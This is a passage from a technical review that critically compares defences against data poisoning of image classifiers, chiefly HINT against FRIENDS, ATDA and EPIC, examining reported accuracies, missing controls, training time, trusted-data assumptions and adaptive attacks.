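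Even an exact slope describes only one run, with one random order of the images, and holds only for small changes. If slightly different noise would send training along a very different path, the slope is a poor guide to the effect of a change large enough to be useful. A better optimiser could also make overfitting worse, since on CIFAR-10 the defender would adjust about 150 million pixel values and have only 1,000 validation images to judge the result.

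## Does it matter which images are changed?

FRIENDS and ATDA change every image, while HINT uses influence scores to choose which images to change. Van and colleagues tested whether changing fewer images works better, but they did not test whether choosing images by influence works better than choosing them at random.

### The argument for a subset

Van and colleagues argue that some examples influence the model more than others, so a defender gains most by concentrating on the most influential ones. They also argue that adding noise to a clean image may push the decision boundary further from where clean data would put it, without any benefit. They use this to explain why FRIENDS and ATDA did worse than no defence at low poison ratios.

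Van and colleagues' evidence that poisons differ comes partly from Yang and colleagues, who designed EPIC. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between 8% effective poisons in training from scratch and 90% in transfer learning to the number of dimensions. A poison aimed at a network trained from scratch has to match a gradient with millions of entries, and few images can do that within the attacker's budget. In transfer learning, it only has to match the much shorter gradient of the last layer. The argument for changing only a subset of images is therefore good for training from scratch but poor for transfer learning, where a defender who skips many poisons leaves many working ones behind. Nobody has counted the effective poisons in the untargeted attacks that Van and colleagues used to test the size of the subset.

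Adversarial training against altered test images offers some outside support. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) describes running a simple attack on every training image, then training adversarially only on the images most vulnerable to it. The resulting models were about as robust as models trained adversarially on every image, and training was 2 to 3.5 times faster.

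### What happens when HINT changes more images

Van and colleagues poisoned 60% of the training images with the untargeted mixture and varied the selection ratio $r$. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five trials. The column for $r = 0$ shows ordinary training.

| Dataset | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.51 ± 0.17 | 92.06 ± 0.08 | 91.94 ± 0.21 | 91.83 ± 0.11 | 91.72 ± 0.15 |
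| MNIST | 96.64 ± 0.12 | 97.13 ± 0.03 | 96.87 ± 0.02 | 96.62 ± 0.03 | 96.46 ± 0.05 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a quarter of the images adds 8.55 points, and changing the other three quarters as well takes away 0.34. Each drop of about 0.1 points after the first quarter could easily be chance (Welch's t-test, p above 0.2 for each). The total drop from $r = 0.25$ to $r = 1$ is probably real (p = 0.004), but it is much smaller than the gain.

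The steps on MNIST are larger than the spread between trials, and they change whether the defence appears to help. At $r = 0.75$ HINT does no better than ordinary training, and at $r = 1$ it is probably slightly worse (p = 0.025). The attack had done little damage to this model, so the noise could repair little, and the harm it does itself becomes visible.

Van and colleagues read the downward trend as evidence for their selection step. It suggests that changing fewer images is slightly better, at least at this poison ratio. But the trend would look much the same if adding noise to any image lowered accuracy slightly, whichever images were chosen. The best percentage on both datasets was the smallest they tried, so 10% or 5% might have worked as well. If every image were poisoned, the best percentage might be much higher.

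The sweep helps explain HINT's lead over its rivals. With noise on every image ($r = 1$), HINT still scores 1.7 points above ATDA and 2.8 above FRIENDS on CIFAR-10 at the same poison ratio, so leaving some images unchanged accounts for very little of its lead. On MNIST, HINT at $r = 1$ only equals ATDA and falls just below FRIENDS, so its lead there comes entirely from leaving some images unchanged.

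### The missing controls

Three additions to the experiment would show what the selection contributes:

- guided noise on a random subset of the same size, to test the choice of images;
- random noise of the same size on the selected subset, to test the direction of the noise;
- a count of the poisons among the selected images.

Van and colleagues could easily have done the count, because they created the poisoned datasets and knew which images were poisons. The closest evidence is Thota and Nilizadeh's work on text, where a similar ranking identified most of the poisons.

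Kuchnik and Smith (2018) tried the random subset in a setting without an attacker in *Efficient Augmentation via Data Subsampling*. They studied data augmentation, which adds shifted, rotated or cropped copies of training images, and asked whether augmenting a few well-chosen images could give the same benefit as augmenting all of them. Each of their three tasks had two classes and 1,000 training images, and for the main comparisons they trained a logistic regression on features from a convolutional network. They chose the images to augment at random, in proportion to their loss, or in proportion to their influence.

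Both informed choices consistently beat the random one. With rotated copies, they matched full augmentation after augmenting 5% to 10% of the images, while random choice needed 90% to 100%. With shifted copies, the differences were smaller on CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes against automobiles). Augmenting a random tenth of the images raised accuracy from 96.3% to 96.8%, augmenting a tenth chosen by the best policy raised it to 97.2%, and augmenting all of them raised it to 97.3%. On photographs of toy animals and human figures, augmenting the tenth chosen by the best policy worked slightly better than augmenting every image, much as HINT did better at $r = 0.25$ than at $r = 1$.

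So the choice of images can matter a great deal. Choosing them by influence worked hardly any better than choosing them by loss, though, and loss needs no inverse Hessian. This may not carry over to HINT, which measures influence on a trusted set. Kuchnik and Smith measured each image's influence on its own loss, and the two are closely tied. Loss is also a poor guide to effective poisons in targeted attacks, as EPIC's designers found. Still, any test of HINT that includes the random control should also include a high-loss control.

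They also found that recomputing the scores during augmentation made little difference, and that an image's influence before augmentation correlated with its influence afterwards (rank correlations between 0.5 and 0.97). This is mildly reassuring for HINT, which chooses its images once, although their scores came from a trained model and HINT's come from a network trained for at most four epochs.

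### How much weight the selected images carry

A detail in the HINT paper could make the sweep mean something quite different. Van and colleagues write the training loss as

$$L(\hat D_{\text{trn}};\theta) = L(\hat D_s;\theta) + L(D_u;\theta)$$

where $\hat D_s$ is the selected set with its noise and $D_u$ is the rest. They define $L$ as an average over whichever set it is applied to. Taken literally, this gives the two sets equal total weight whatever their sizes, so each selected image counts $(1-r)/r$ times as much as an unselected one. At $r = 0.25$ that is three times as much, at $r = 0.5$ the weights are equal, and at $r = 0.75$ a selected image counts for a third.

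The formula contradicts Van and colleagues' definition, under which the loss on the whole training set would be an ordinary average, $r\,L(\hat D_s;\theta) + (1-r)\,L(D_u;\theta)$. Ordinary training on shuffled batches would also weight all images equally. The instructions published with their code explain how to set the ratio but don't mention weights, so they don't show which weighting the code uses. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main experiments, because they use $r = 0.5$.

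By a rough calculation, the choice of images matters in the sweep. Suppose that HINT's noise makes every poison it is added to harmless. The CIFAR-10 training set has 29,400 poisons. A random quarter of the images would contain 7,350 of them, leaving 22,050 active, or 45% of the training set. Interpolating between the undefended results at poison ratios of 0.4 and 0.6 gives an accuracy of about 89.6%, well below HINT's 92.06%. If every selected image were a poison, 35% of the set would remain active, and the same method would give about 91.9%. With equal weights, the result at $r = 0.25$ therefore suggests that the scores find poisons far more often than random selection would.

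Under the loss as written, the unselected images carry half the total weight at every $r$ below 1. If selection is random, 60% of them are poisons, so active poisons carry 30% of the weight whether $r$ is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Undefended accuracy at a poison ratio of 0.3 would be about 92.1%, which is close to all three of HINT's results. This would explain why accuracy changes so little with $r$, even if HINT selected images no better than chance.

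The calculation is crude because accuracy may not fall linearly between the measured ratios, a heavily weighted image is not the same as several different images, and guided noise on one image can offset poison in another. But it shows that the sweep can't count as evidence for influence-based selection until someone checks the weights.

Part of the benefit of augmenting well-chosen images may have come from counting them more often. When Kuchnik and Smith augmented an image, its copies made it count several times, so they tried reducing the copies' weight to restore the image's original weight. This made almost no difference on MNIST and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, at least with rotation.

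### Which poisons are left in a targeted attack

Changing a random half of the images would miss about 245 of the 490 poisons in the targeted experiments. If 8% of gradient-matching poisons are effective, that would leave about 20 of the 39 or so effective ones unchanged. It is unclear whether 20 are enough for the attack to succeed, because EPIC's designers looked for the smallest set that still worked. The attack's failure in all five trials against HINT could therefore mean that HINT selects images well, or that the attack fails once half of its effective poisons stop working.

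Good selection is doubtful here, because a targeted poison barely affects the average validation loss and because HINT makes its choice so early. EPIC waits 10 epochs or more before it removes anything from a network trained from scratch, and then repeats its search, because some effective poisons become isolated only later. HINT chooses once, before epoch 5. (The two methods look for different things, so an image that EPIC can't yet detect might already have a high influence score.)

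Transfer learning is a harder test of coverage. About 90% of the poisons are effective, so changing a random half of the images would leave about 220 working poisons in a retraining set of 4,900. Yet HINT stopped 8 of the 10 transfer attacks. Either the scores found well over half of the poisons, or noise on other images compensated for those they missed, as it does in the three-point example when only the clean point $(2,2)$ is changed.

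The unusual make-up of the transfer set may have helped the influence scores pick out the poisons. Almost every image with the intended label was a poison, so the last layer had to learn that class from poisons. The poisons would then strongly affect the validation loss, mostly by lowering it, because they are correctly labelled pictures with small changes. HINT ranks images by the absolute size of their scores, so it could select the poisons for being helpful. A defence that selected only harmful images would tend to leave them unchanged.

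### Reweighting and perturbing noisy brain scans

Van and colleagues' follow-up on brain scans used simulated scanner noise and had no attacker. They selected only harmful images, and compared adding guided noise to them (Influence-based Sample Perturbation, ISP) with giving harmful images more weight (Influence-based Sample Reweighing, ISR). The baselines included adversarial training and Noise2Void, which trains a network to clean the scans before they reach the classifier. The table gives test accuracy in per cent over five trials.

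| Method | Gaussian, clean test | Rician, clean test | Gaussian, half of test noisy | Rician, half of test noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.77 ± 0.84 | 86.50 ± 3.38 | 88.89 ± 0.88 | 88.44 ± 2.43 |
| Adversarial training | 88.38 ± 1.47 | 86.85 ± 1.62 | 88.95 ± 0.94 | 89.04 ± 0.54 |
| Noise2Void | 88.12 ± 1.69 | 83.92 ± 2.52 | 89.08 ± 1.70 | 86.78 ± 1.79 |
| Reweighting (ISR) | 88.79 ± 1.75 | 88.12 ± 2.28 | 89.17 ± 1.09 | 89.49 ± 1.82 |
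| Perturbing (ISP) | 89.52 ± 2.61 | 89.49 ± 1.45 | 90.73 ± 1.58 | 90.54 ± 1.19 |

Where perturbing does better than reweighting or ordinary training, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level in any single column. The closest to significance is its lead over ordinary training with Gaussian noise and a half-noisy test set (p = 0.06).

ISR gives the most harmful images twice the weight of the most helpful ones, which should raise the validation loss if the scores are right. Van and colleagues explain that this makes training emphasise the difficult images. If the influence formula predicted the effects of reweighting well, ISR should have done worse than ordinary training, but it did slightly better in all four columns. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they fit the failed reweighting predictions in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*.

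The comparison between perturbing and reweighting may also be confounded. The paper gives ISP the same two-part loss as HINT, and with $r = 0.1$ each perturbed image would count nine times as much as an unperturbed one. For ISR, Van and colleagues chose a maximum weight of 2 because much larger weights slow training. If the code follows the formula, ISP reweights images far more strongly than ISR does, in addition to adding noise.

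Every training scan was noisy, so selecting a subset couldn't separate damaged images from clean ones, and about nine tenths of the scans kept all their noise. If perturbing helped, it did so by changing a couple of hundred of the roughly 2,300 scans. The researchers chose these using scores from the clean scans of about a dozen patients. They didn't try perturbing a random tenth, or using HINT's earlier rule of ranking images by the absolute size of their scores, so the experiment can't show whether selecting harmful images was an improvement.

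## What the noise costs in test accuracy and training time

A defence lowers test accuracy and adds computing time in every training run, whether or not anyone has poisoned the data. Both effects vary widely between defences, and the published accuracy figures for a single defence can differ by ten points between papers.

### Why noise can lower accuracy or raise it

Large enough noise hides the fine texture that separates similar classes, and Van and colleagues add that it breaks the spatial relationships between neighbouring pixels. Noise on clean images can also push the decision boundary away from where training on clean data would put it. Liu and colleagues warn that large random noise over-smooths the loss, which leaves the model insensitive to small differences that it must detect.

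The three-point example shows when the smoothing hurts and when it helps. Suppose that the defender adds fresh random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every $x$ at every step. Averaged over the noise, the loss on a point becomes

$$\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2+\tfrac12\sigma^2\theta^2$$

The second term penalises a steep slope. It changes the final slope $\theta$ from $7/6$ to $7/(6+3\sigma^2)$ when the training set contains the poison $(1,2)$, and from 1 to $9/(9+3\sigma^2)$ when it contains the original point $(2,2)$ instead. At $\sigma^2 = 1/3$ the noise cancels the attack, returning the slope to 1 and reducing the validation loss from 0.0139 to zero. Without an attack, the same noise lowers the slope from 1 to 0.9 and raises the validation loss from zero to 0.005. On these figures, the noise is worth adding only if an attack is more than about 26% likely.

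Training noise can also raise test accuracy. Even without poison, networks often fit quirks of their training images too closely, which can make them too sensitive to small changes in their input. Noise then works like random cropping and flipping, which improve accuracy on clean data.

### Accuracy without an attack

Van and colleagues also trained every defence on unpoisoned data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five trials.

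| Defence | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.86 ± 0.26 | 98.44 ± 0.02 |
| HINT | 93.64 ± 0.12 | 98.87 ± 0.01 |
| ATDA | 91.82 ± 0.17 | 98.45 ± 0.11 |
| FRIENDS | 89.25 ± 0.53 | 98.33 ± 0.09 |
| EPIC | 87.28 ± 0.71 | 98.06 ± 0.05 |

HINT lowers test accuracy by 0.22 points on CIFAR-10, which could be chance (Welch's t-test, p = 0.14), and raises it by 0.43 points on MNIST, far more than the variation between trials. The text of the HINT paper reports the reverse, a loss of 0.22 points on MNIST and a gain on CIFAR-10. But 0.22 matches the CIFAR-10 row of the table, so the text probably swaps the dataset names.

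Even with no poison, the other defences lower CIFAR-10 accuracy by between 2 and 6.6 points. In the untargeted attacks, going from no poison to a fully poisoned training set lowers HINT's CIFAR-10 accuracy by 2.85 points, EPIC's by 2.55, FRIENDS' by 2.49 and ATDA's by 2.41, so HINT's lead over each rival shrinks slightly. HINT therefore came first on CIFAR-10 because its noise lowers accuracy less, and there is no sign that it resists the poison better. It does seem to resist better on MNIST, where full poisoning lowers its accuracy by 10 points and that of the others by between 18 and 21.

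One likely reason HINT lowers test accuracy so little is that it adds less noise than FRIENDS. Both have a nominal budget of 0.062, but the random component of FRIENDS shifts every pixel value of every image by the full amount, and friendly noise is added on top. HINT changes only half of the images, and the update rule in the paper changes each pixel in proportion to its influence, so many pixels may hardly move. Van and colleagues don't report the average size of the noise HINT added, so we can't tell whether guided noise harms accuracy less than random noise of the same size or whether HINT simply adds less noise.

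### Raising the noise budget

They did vary HINT's budget, with 60% of the training images poisoned by the untargeted mixture:

| Dataset | β = 0.031 | β = 0.062 | β = 0.125 | β = 0.251 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.80 ± 0.18 | 91.94 ± 0.21 | 91.77 ± 0.13 | 91.40 ± 0.20 |
| MNIST | 96.76 ± 0.01 | 96.87 ± 0.02 | 96.74 ± 0.05 | 96.43 ± 0.01 |

Raising HINT's noise limit eightfold changes CIFAR-10 accuracy by about half a point at most. Liu and colleagues lost more than 4 points with Bernoulli noise of 0.125 on every pixel, which supports the idea that most of HINT's changes stay well within the limit. Some changes do reach it, because raising the limit from 0.125 to 0.251 lowered accuracy by 0.37 points (p = 0.01), which could happen only if some pixels changed by more than 0.125.

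Van and colleagues explain the peak at 0.062 by saying that smaller noise can't counter the attacker's changes and larger noise damages the images. The claim about larger noise is plausible, but the claim about smaller noise fits poorly with MNIST, where the best defensive budget was the same as on CIFAR-10 even though the attacker's budget was about ten times as large. On CIFAR-10, the rise between budgets of 0.031 and 0.062 could easily be chance (p = 0.29).

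At the largest budget, HINT does slightly worse on MNIST than ordinary training, which reached 96.64%. A sweep on clean data would separate the accuracy lost to the noise from the accuracy it restores, but the paper doesn't include one.

### Accuracy under targeted attack

A targeted attack barely affects general accuracy, so test accuracy in those experiments is nearly a second measurement of how much each defence itself lowers accuracy. HINT doesn't always have the highest test accuracy in them.

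| Defence | Gradient matching | MetaPoison | Bullseye Polytope | Feature collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.69 | 87.48 | 91.41 | 89.40 |
| HINT | 92.99 | 87.15 | 92.41 | 92.21 |
| ATDA | 93.64 | 87.45 | 89.50 | 88.37 |
| FRIENDS | 89.17 | 78.26 | 89.53 | 88.84 |
| EPIC | 90.36 | 86.68 | 89.65 | 89.19 |

ATDA keeps the most accuracy when the victim trains from scratch, probably because it barely changed the training images. Van and colleagues cut its budget from 0.25 to 0.062 to match the other defences in these tests. If 0.062 is a limit on Euclidean length, as Tao and colleagues typically use, spreading it evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each pixel value by less than a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. If it is a limit per pixel, ATDA's 93.64% accuracy is hard to believe, because Tao and colleagues reached only 85.18% on clean data with half that budget. Van and colleagues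 used a milder variant called friendly adversarial training, which picks the least harmful change that still makes the model misclassify the image, but that is unlikely to account for eight points. A tiny budget would also explain why gradient matching still succeeded in three of five trials.

HINT lowers test accuracy by 0.7 points relative to the undefended model under gradient matching. This drop is larger than on clean data and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). In the transfer experiments, HINT raises accuracy by 1.0 point under Bullseye Polytope and 2.8 points under feature collision, but only the feature collision gain is clearly larger than the variation between trials (p = 0.01).

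HINT's noise draws on 1,000 trusted images that the undefended model did not use. The victim's top layers were retraining on only 4,900 images there, so adding these clean images to the undefended model's retraining set would have enlarged it by a fifth and might have produced the same gain. When the victim trains from scratch on 49,000 images, the trusted set is too small to matter much.

Van and colleagues switched off random crops and flips for the MetaPoison attack. In that column, the noise lowers test accuracy by 9.2 points with FRIENDS and 0.3 points with HINT.

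### The same defence in different papers

A defence's test accuracy depends heavily on who ran it. This table compares the results in the FRIENDS and EPIC papers with those in the HINT paper. Brackets show the difference, in percentage points, from the undefended model in the same paper.

| Defence and attack | Designers' paper | HINT paper |
|---|---|---|
| FRIENDS, gradient matching | 91.52 (−2.0) | 89.17 (−4.5) |
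| FRIENDS, MetaPoison | 90.82 (+3.2) | 78.26 (−9.2) |
| FRIENDS, Bullseye Polytope | 79.35 (−12.8) | 89.53 (−1.9) |
| EPIC, Bullseye Polytope | 94.80 (+0.1) | 89.65 (−1.8) |

The MetaPoison gap arises because Liu and colleagues used crops and flips only for the defended model, while Van and colleagues used them for neither model.

The gradient-matching gap is harder to explain, because the two set-ups are nearly identical. Both groups trained ResNet-18 for 80 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule, gave the attacker a budget of 0.062, and used Bernoulli noise. Their undefended models agree to within 0.2 points. Van and colleagues trained on 49,000 images instead of 50,000, which can't account for a 2.4-point difference. The most visible difference is that Liu and colleagues tuned the step size and the weight $\lambda$ that rewards large friendly noise, while Van and colleagues used default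 values. Hong and colleagues, who tested FRIENDS independently in their work on denoising, found that it lowered accuracy by 4.7 points under gradient matching. Someone who adopts FRIENDS without tuning it will probably lose four or five points.

In transfer learning, Liu and colleagues reported that their own friendly noise lowered test accuracy by 12.8 points, far more than other groups found. Hong and colleagues measured a loss of 3.3 points under Bullseye Polytope, and Van and colleagues reported 1.9 in the HINT paper. If Liu and colleagues computed the noise with a random last layer in place, that would explain their larger loss. The share of poisons also differed, at 1% in their retraining data and 10% in Van and colleagues' small transfer set.

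That small set also hurts EPIC, which removes images from it. Yang and colleagues retrained on 50,000 images, so they had enough to drop some. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) also reports that EPIC stopped every attack in its fine-tuning tests but considerably reduced accuracy across several feature extractors and attack budgets.

EPIC's figures are inconsistent even within the HINT paper. Its accuracy is 87.28% on clean CIFAR-10 data and 90.36% when 490 of the images are gradient-matching poisons. Poison should not raise accuracy by three points, and the difference is far too large for chance. The paper gives the same EPIC settings for both experiments, so something else must have changed between them. The run with the lower figure may have removed too many images, since Yang and colleagues found that EPIC's accuracy at 40 epochs fell from 90.92% at its mildest setting to 87.03% at its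 strictest.

These gaps are large enough to reverse rankings. Under gradient matching, FRIENDS beats EPIC by 1.5 points in Liu and colleagues' comparison but loses to it by 1.2 in the HINT paper. HINT's lead over FRIENDS under that attack is 3.8 points. If FRIENDS had lost only the 2 points of accuracy that its designers reported, the lead would shrink to about 1.3. HINT has no second measurement, so nobody knows how much its figures would differ if another group measured them.

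The results so far are all from easy datasets. Yang and colleagues also trained on Tiny ImageNet, where the undefended model reached 61.80% test accuracy. EPIC lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and training on simulated poisons lowered it by 8.3.

### Training time

Training times are comparable only within a paper because hardware differs between papers. Van and colleagues timed each method on CIFAR-10 using a Tesla V100 graphics processor.

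| Method | Time (s) | Relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 1.00 |
| HINT, r = 0.25 | 2,113 | 1.32 |
| FRIENDS | 2,426 | 1.52 |
| HINT, r = 0.5 | 2,427 | 1.52 |
| HINT, r = 0.75 | 2,745 | 1.72 |
| HINT, r = 1 | 2,875 | 1.80 |
| EPIC | 3,147 | 1.97 |
| ATDA | 5,760 | 3.60 |

Raising $r$ from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 314 seconds to HINT's training time, and raising it to 0.75 adds another 318. Going from 0.75 to 1 adds only 130, because at $r = 1$ HINT has nothing to select and skips that step. Selection therefore takes about 190 seconds, and computing noise for every image takes about 420 seconds per update, as long as 21 ordinary epochs.

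HINT does this work only a few times, so its relative overhead should fall in longer runs. With the same three updates in a 200-epoch run, the overhead at $r = 0.5$ would be about 20%. FRIENDS computes its friendly noise only once. ATDA searches for new changes at every step, so the time it adds grows with the length of training.

Liu and colleagues found that training on an A40 processor took 37 minutes with FRIENDS and 48 with EPIC. EPIC therefore took 1.3 times as long, the same ratio as in the HINT paper. Ordinary adversarial training took 2 hours 37 minutes. Training on simulated poisons at its strongest setting took 4.5 hours and reached 91.29% accuracy, slightly below FRIENDS. Both defences stopped every gradient-matching attack.

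Yang and colleagues report a smaller overhead for EPIC. A 40-epoch run took 22 minutes with EPIC and 15 minutes with no defence. EPIC drops images during training, which shortens later epochs, so its strictest setting took only 17 minutes. On Tiny ImageNet, EPIC and ordinary training each took an hour, while the defence that uses simulated poisons took seven hours.

Plain uniform noise adds almost no training time, and it also stopped gradient matching in Liu and colleagues' test. Neither HINT nor friendly noise has shown a benefit against gradient matching that would justify training for about 50% longer.

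### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Granziol (2026) argues in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* that suppressing poison must reduce a model's ability to fit data. The proof is for kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the similarity $k(x,x')$ between a new input and each training example and uses a penalty $\lambda$ to discourage extreme weights. Very wide neural networks behave much like this method.

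The attack in the model is a backdoor. The attacker inserts $m$ nearly identical examples at a point $\zeta$, all with the wrong label $y_t$, and later presents a trigger input $x_0$ that resembles them. Granziol assumes that the poisons dominate the prediction at $x_0$ and that other examples barely interfere. They then shift that prediction by

$$\Delta f(x_0) = k(x_0,\zeta)\,y_t\,\frac{m}{n\lambda + k(\zeta,\zeta)\,m}$$

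The shift grows in proportion to $m$ at first and then levels off. The defence is a penalty of strength $w$ on how sharply the model responds to small changes in the input. Granziol measures fitting capacity by the effective degrees of freedom,

$$\text{df}(w) = \text{tr}\big[K(K+\lambda I+wG)^{-1}\big]$$

where $K$ holds the similarities between training examples and $G$ is built from their gradients with respect to the input. The theorem is that capacity falls and the error on the training data rises as $w$ increases.

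The random noise in the three-point example is a simple case of this. It adds the term $\tfrac12\sigma^2\theta^2$, which penalises the squared gradient of the prediction $\theta x$ with respect to $x$. This term made the model fit clean data worse.

But the theorem is about error on the *training* data, and fitting that data less closely can improve test accuracy. In the same example, the penalty moved the attacked model to exactly the right slope. The proof also uses a different penalty from the one in the stated defence. The stated penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, which for squared loss is $(f-y)\nabla_x f$. This is zero wherever the model fits its label perfectly, so a model that fits every training example perfectly incurs no penalty. The matrix $G$ instead penalises the gradient of the prediction, $\nabla_x f$, which can be nonzero even where the fit is perfect.

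Granziol's experiments do show a steep trade-off in practice. A 110-layer network trained on CIFAR images with a poison ratio of 0.02, a small L-shaped trigger, and random crops and flips gave these results, in per cent:

| Penalty strength | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85 | 82.10 | 84.19 | 88.18 |
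| 30,000 | 79.18 | 71.96 | 82.28 | 81.99 |
| 100,000 | 75.17 | 6.63 | 79.05 | 70.68 |

At 90 epochs, giving up the last 4 points of accuracy cuts attack success from 72% to 7%. Training for longer recovers those points but also restores almost all of the attack's success. Longer training slightly improves the trade-off at the weaker settings, but at about 79% accuracy the attack succeeds about 70% of the time however long training lasts. These results only partly support Granziol's conclusion that longer training improves the trade-off.

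Of the defences compared here, the result applies most directly to ATDA and the random noise in FRIENDS. To a first approximation, adversarial training, which ATDA uses, adds a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, as Granziol points out, and small random noise penalises the gradient of the prediction. So both make the model less sensitive to its input, and both lose accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data.

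HINT has no such penalty. It moves each chosen image in a single direction to lower the loss on trusted data, and nothing in its objective rewards a less sensitive model. The theorem also covers clusters of mislabelled examples, whereas Van and colleagues tested correctly labelled poisons. In the lay summary of *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol claims only that this particular defence somewhat reduces ordinary predictive performance. The paper's conclusion is that no defence can eliminate poisoning without a loss of expressive power, but the theorem covers only one kind of penalty. It gives no reason to expect an unavoidable loss of predictive performance from influence-guided noise, and HINT's gain on clean MNIST data suggests there may not always be one.

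## What the defences assume about the attacker and the trusted data

When Van and colleagues compared HINT with FRIENDS, ATDA and EPIC, only HINT had images known to be clean. They set aside 1,000 such images from each dataset to guide its choice of which training images to change and how. A fair comparison would give every defence the same clean images. Needing a trusted set is often a mild requirement, since most developers want some reliable data for checking a finished model. Van and colleagues have in mind an organisation with a little clean, human-labelled data and a lot of unverified data from outside.

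### What 1,000 clean images are worth

At low poison ratios, the trusted images make little difference. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, every method still trains on 39,200 clean images. HINT's results look most impressive at $\rho = 1.0$, where it is the only method with any clean images, having 1,000.

On MNIST at that ratio, HINT reached 88.92% accuracy, more than eight points above ATDA. But MNIST is so easy that a small convolutional network typically exceeds 90% after training on only 1,000 clean digits. A defender with HINT's trusted set might therefore have done better by training on that set alone.

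On CIFAR-10, 1,000 trusted images are far too few to train a good classifier on their own, but they could help a lot when combined with the poisoned ones. In *Efficient Availability Attacks*, undefended models reached 76% to 84% accuracy when 95% of their data were poisoned. Adding the trusted images to Van and colleagues' fully poisoned set would make 2% of it clean, which might raise the undefended model's accuracy well above 48.62%.

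Three controls would show how much of HINT's lead comes from its noise:

- training on the trusted images alone;
- adding them to the training set of every method, including ordinary training;
- training each rival as usual and then fine-tuning it on the trusted images.

The rivals could also have used the images to tune their settings, which Van and colleagues left at default values.

### When the trusted set is small, unrepresentative or poisoned

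No published study appears to have varied the size or make-up of HINT's trusted set. Sampling error in the average validation gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so a set of 250 would make the guidance about twice as noisy as a set of 1,000. The follow-up on brain scans used clean scans from only about a dozen patients, and guided noise still did slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance.

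An unrepresentative trusted set may be a worse problem, and adding more images of the same kind would not fix it. Van and colleagues took their trusted images from the same dataset as the training and test images, so the trusted set was as representative as it could be. A hospital that trusts only its own scans, but also trains on scans from other hospitals, would be guiding the noise to suit its own scanner and patients.

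Better evidence exists about poisoned trusted sets, although none of it concerns HINT. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) added some bad examples to the clean data that five defences rely on. The first four rows of the table concern backdoor attacks, and the last concerns wrong labels.

| Defence and measure | Bad examples in trusted set | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
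| Frequency Detector, share of poisons found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD, ranking of poisoned above clean models | 10 of 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse, attack success | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU, attack success | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| MW-Net, test accuracy | 20 of 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that performance collapses when less than 1% of the trusted set is poisoned. This is true of I-BAU, but the poisoned share in their tests ranges from 0.8% to 20%. Of the five defences, MW-Net is the closest to HINT, because it weights training examples by how they affect the loss on trusted data. It was also the most tolerant, and still beat ordinary training (69.99%) with a fifth of its trusted labels wrong.

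The three-point example suggests why an average over the trusted set can absorb some contamination. Suppose that a share $q$ of the trusted set consists of copies of the poison $(1,2)$ and the rest of copies of $(1,1)$. At $\theta = 7/6$, the validation gradient becomes

$$(1-q)\cdot\tfrac{1}{6} + q\cdot\left(-\tfrac{5}{6}\right) = \tfrac{1}{6} - q$$

With $q = 0.01$, the guidance is only 6% weaker. At $q = 1/6$ it disappears, and beyond that the defender pushes the model in the attacker's direction. Even when $q < 1/6$, the validation loss is lowest at $\theta = 1 + q$ instead of 1, so the defence steers training towards a slightly wrong model.

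A real network could be more or less tolerant than this. If it has learned an untargeted attack's patterns, it already fits trusted images that contain them, so those images have small gradients and mostly dilute the guidance. Targeted poisons could do more harm, since the attacker designs their gradients to help the attack and benefits when the loss on them falls.

Poisoned images are hard to keep out of the trusted set. A random sample of 1,000 images from a dataset with 1% poison would contain about ten poisoned images, and the chance of drawing none is about one in 23,000. Zeng and colleagues found that people who tried to pick out clean images did little better than chance when the attacker had changed only pixels. Human labelling therefore can't guarantee a clean trusted set, so the defender has to know where the images came from.

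META-SIFT tries to find a clean subset of the poisoned data by splitting the dataset so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. It assumes that poisons differ statistically from clean images. The META-SIFT paper reports that the selected images were all clean under a wide range of attacks. The method might supply HINT with a trusted set at moderate poison ratios, but at $\rho = 1.0$ there are no clean images to find.

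### Can an attacker plan for random noise?

Van and colleagues criticise earlier defences as easy to defeat with attacks that take the defence into account, but they do not report testing HINT against such attacks. Their targeted attacker knows the dataset, the network design and the training scheme, but acts as if there were no defence.

Liu and colleagues concede that an adaptive attacker could work around the friendly noise in FRIENDS, which comes from a known optimisation, but argue that the random noise is too varied to anticipate. If each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image can move up or down, there are $2^{3072}$ possible patterns, and the program draws a new one at every step.

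The number of patterns matters less than this suggests, because the attacker only needs a poison that works on average across them, and a modest random sample is enough to estimate that average. Liu and colleagues point out that attackers already handle random crops and flips this way. Noise may still protect the model, because there may be no poison within the attacker's budget that works on average, but only experiments can show that.

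The experiment used the Sleeper Agent backdoor attack. The attacker first crafted poisons with random noise included, and then with friendly noise from earlier runs as well. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over 24 poisoned datasets.

| What the attacker planned for | No defence | FRIENDS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.48 ± 7.58 | 21.52 ± 8.39 |
| Random noise | 80.25 ± 8.13 | 31.05 ± 9.45 |
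| Random and friendly noise | 79.08 ± 8.30 | 30.50 ± 9.40 |

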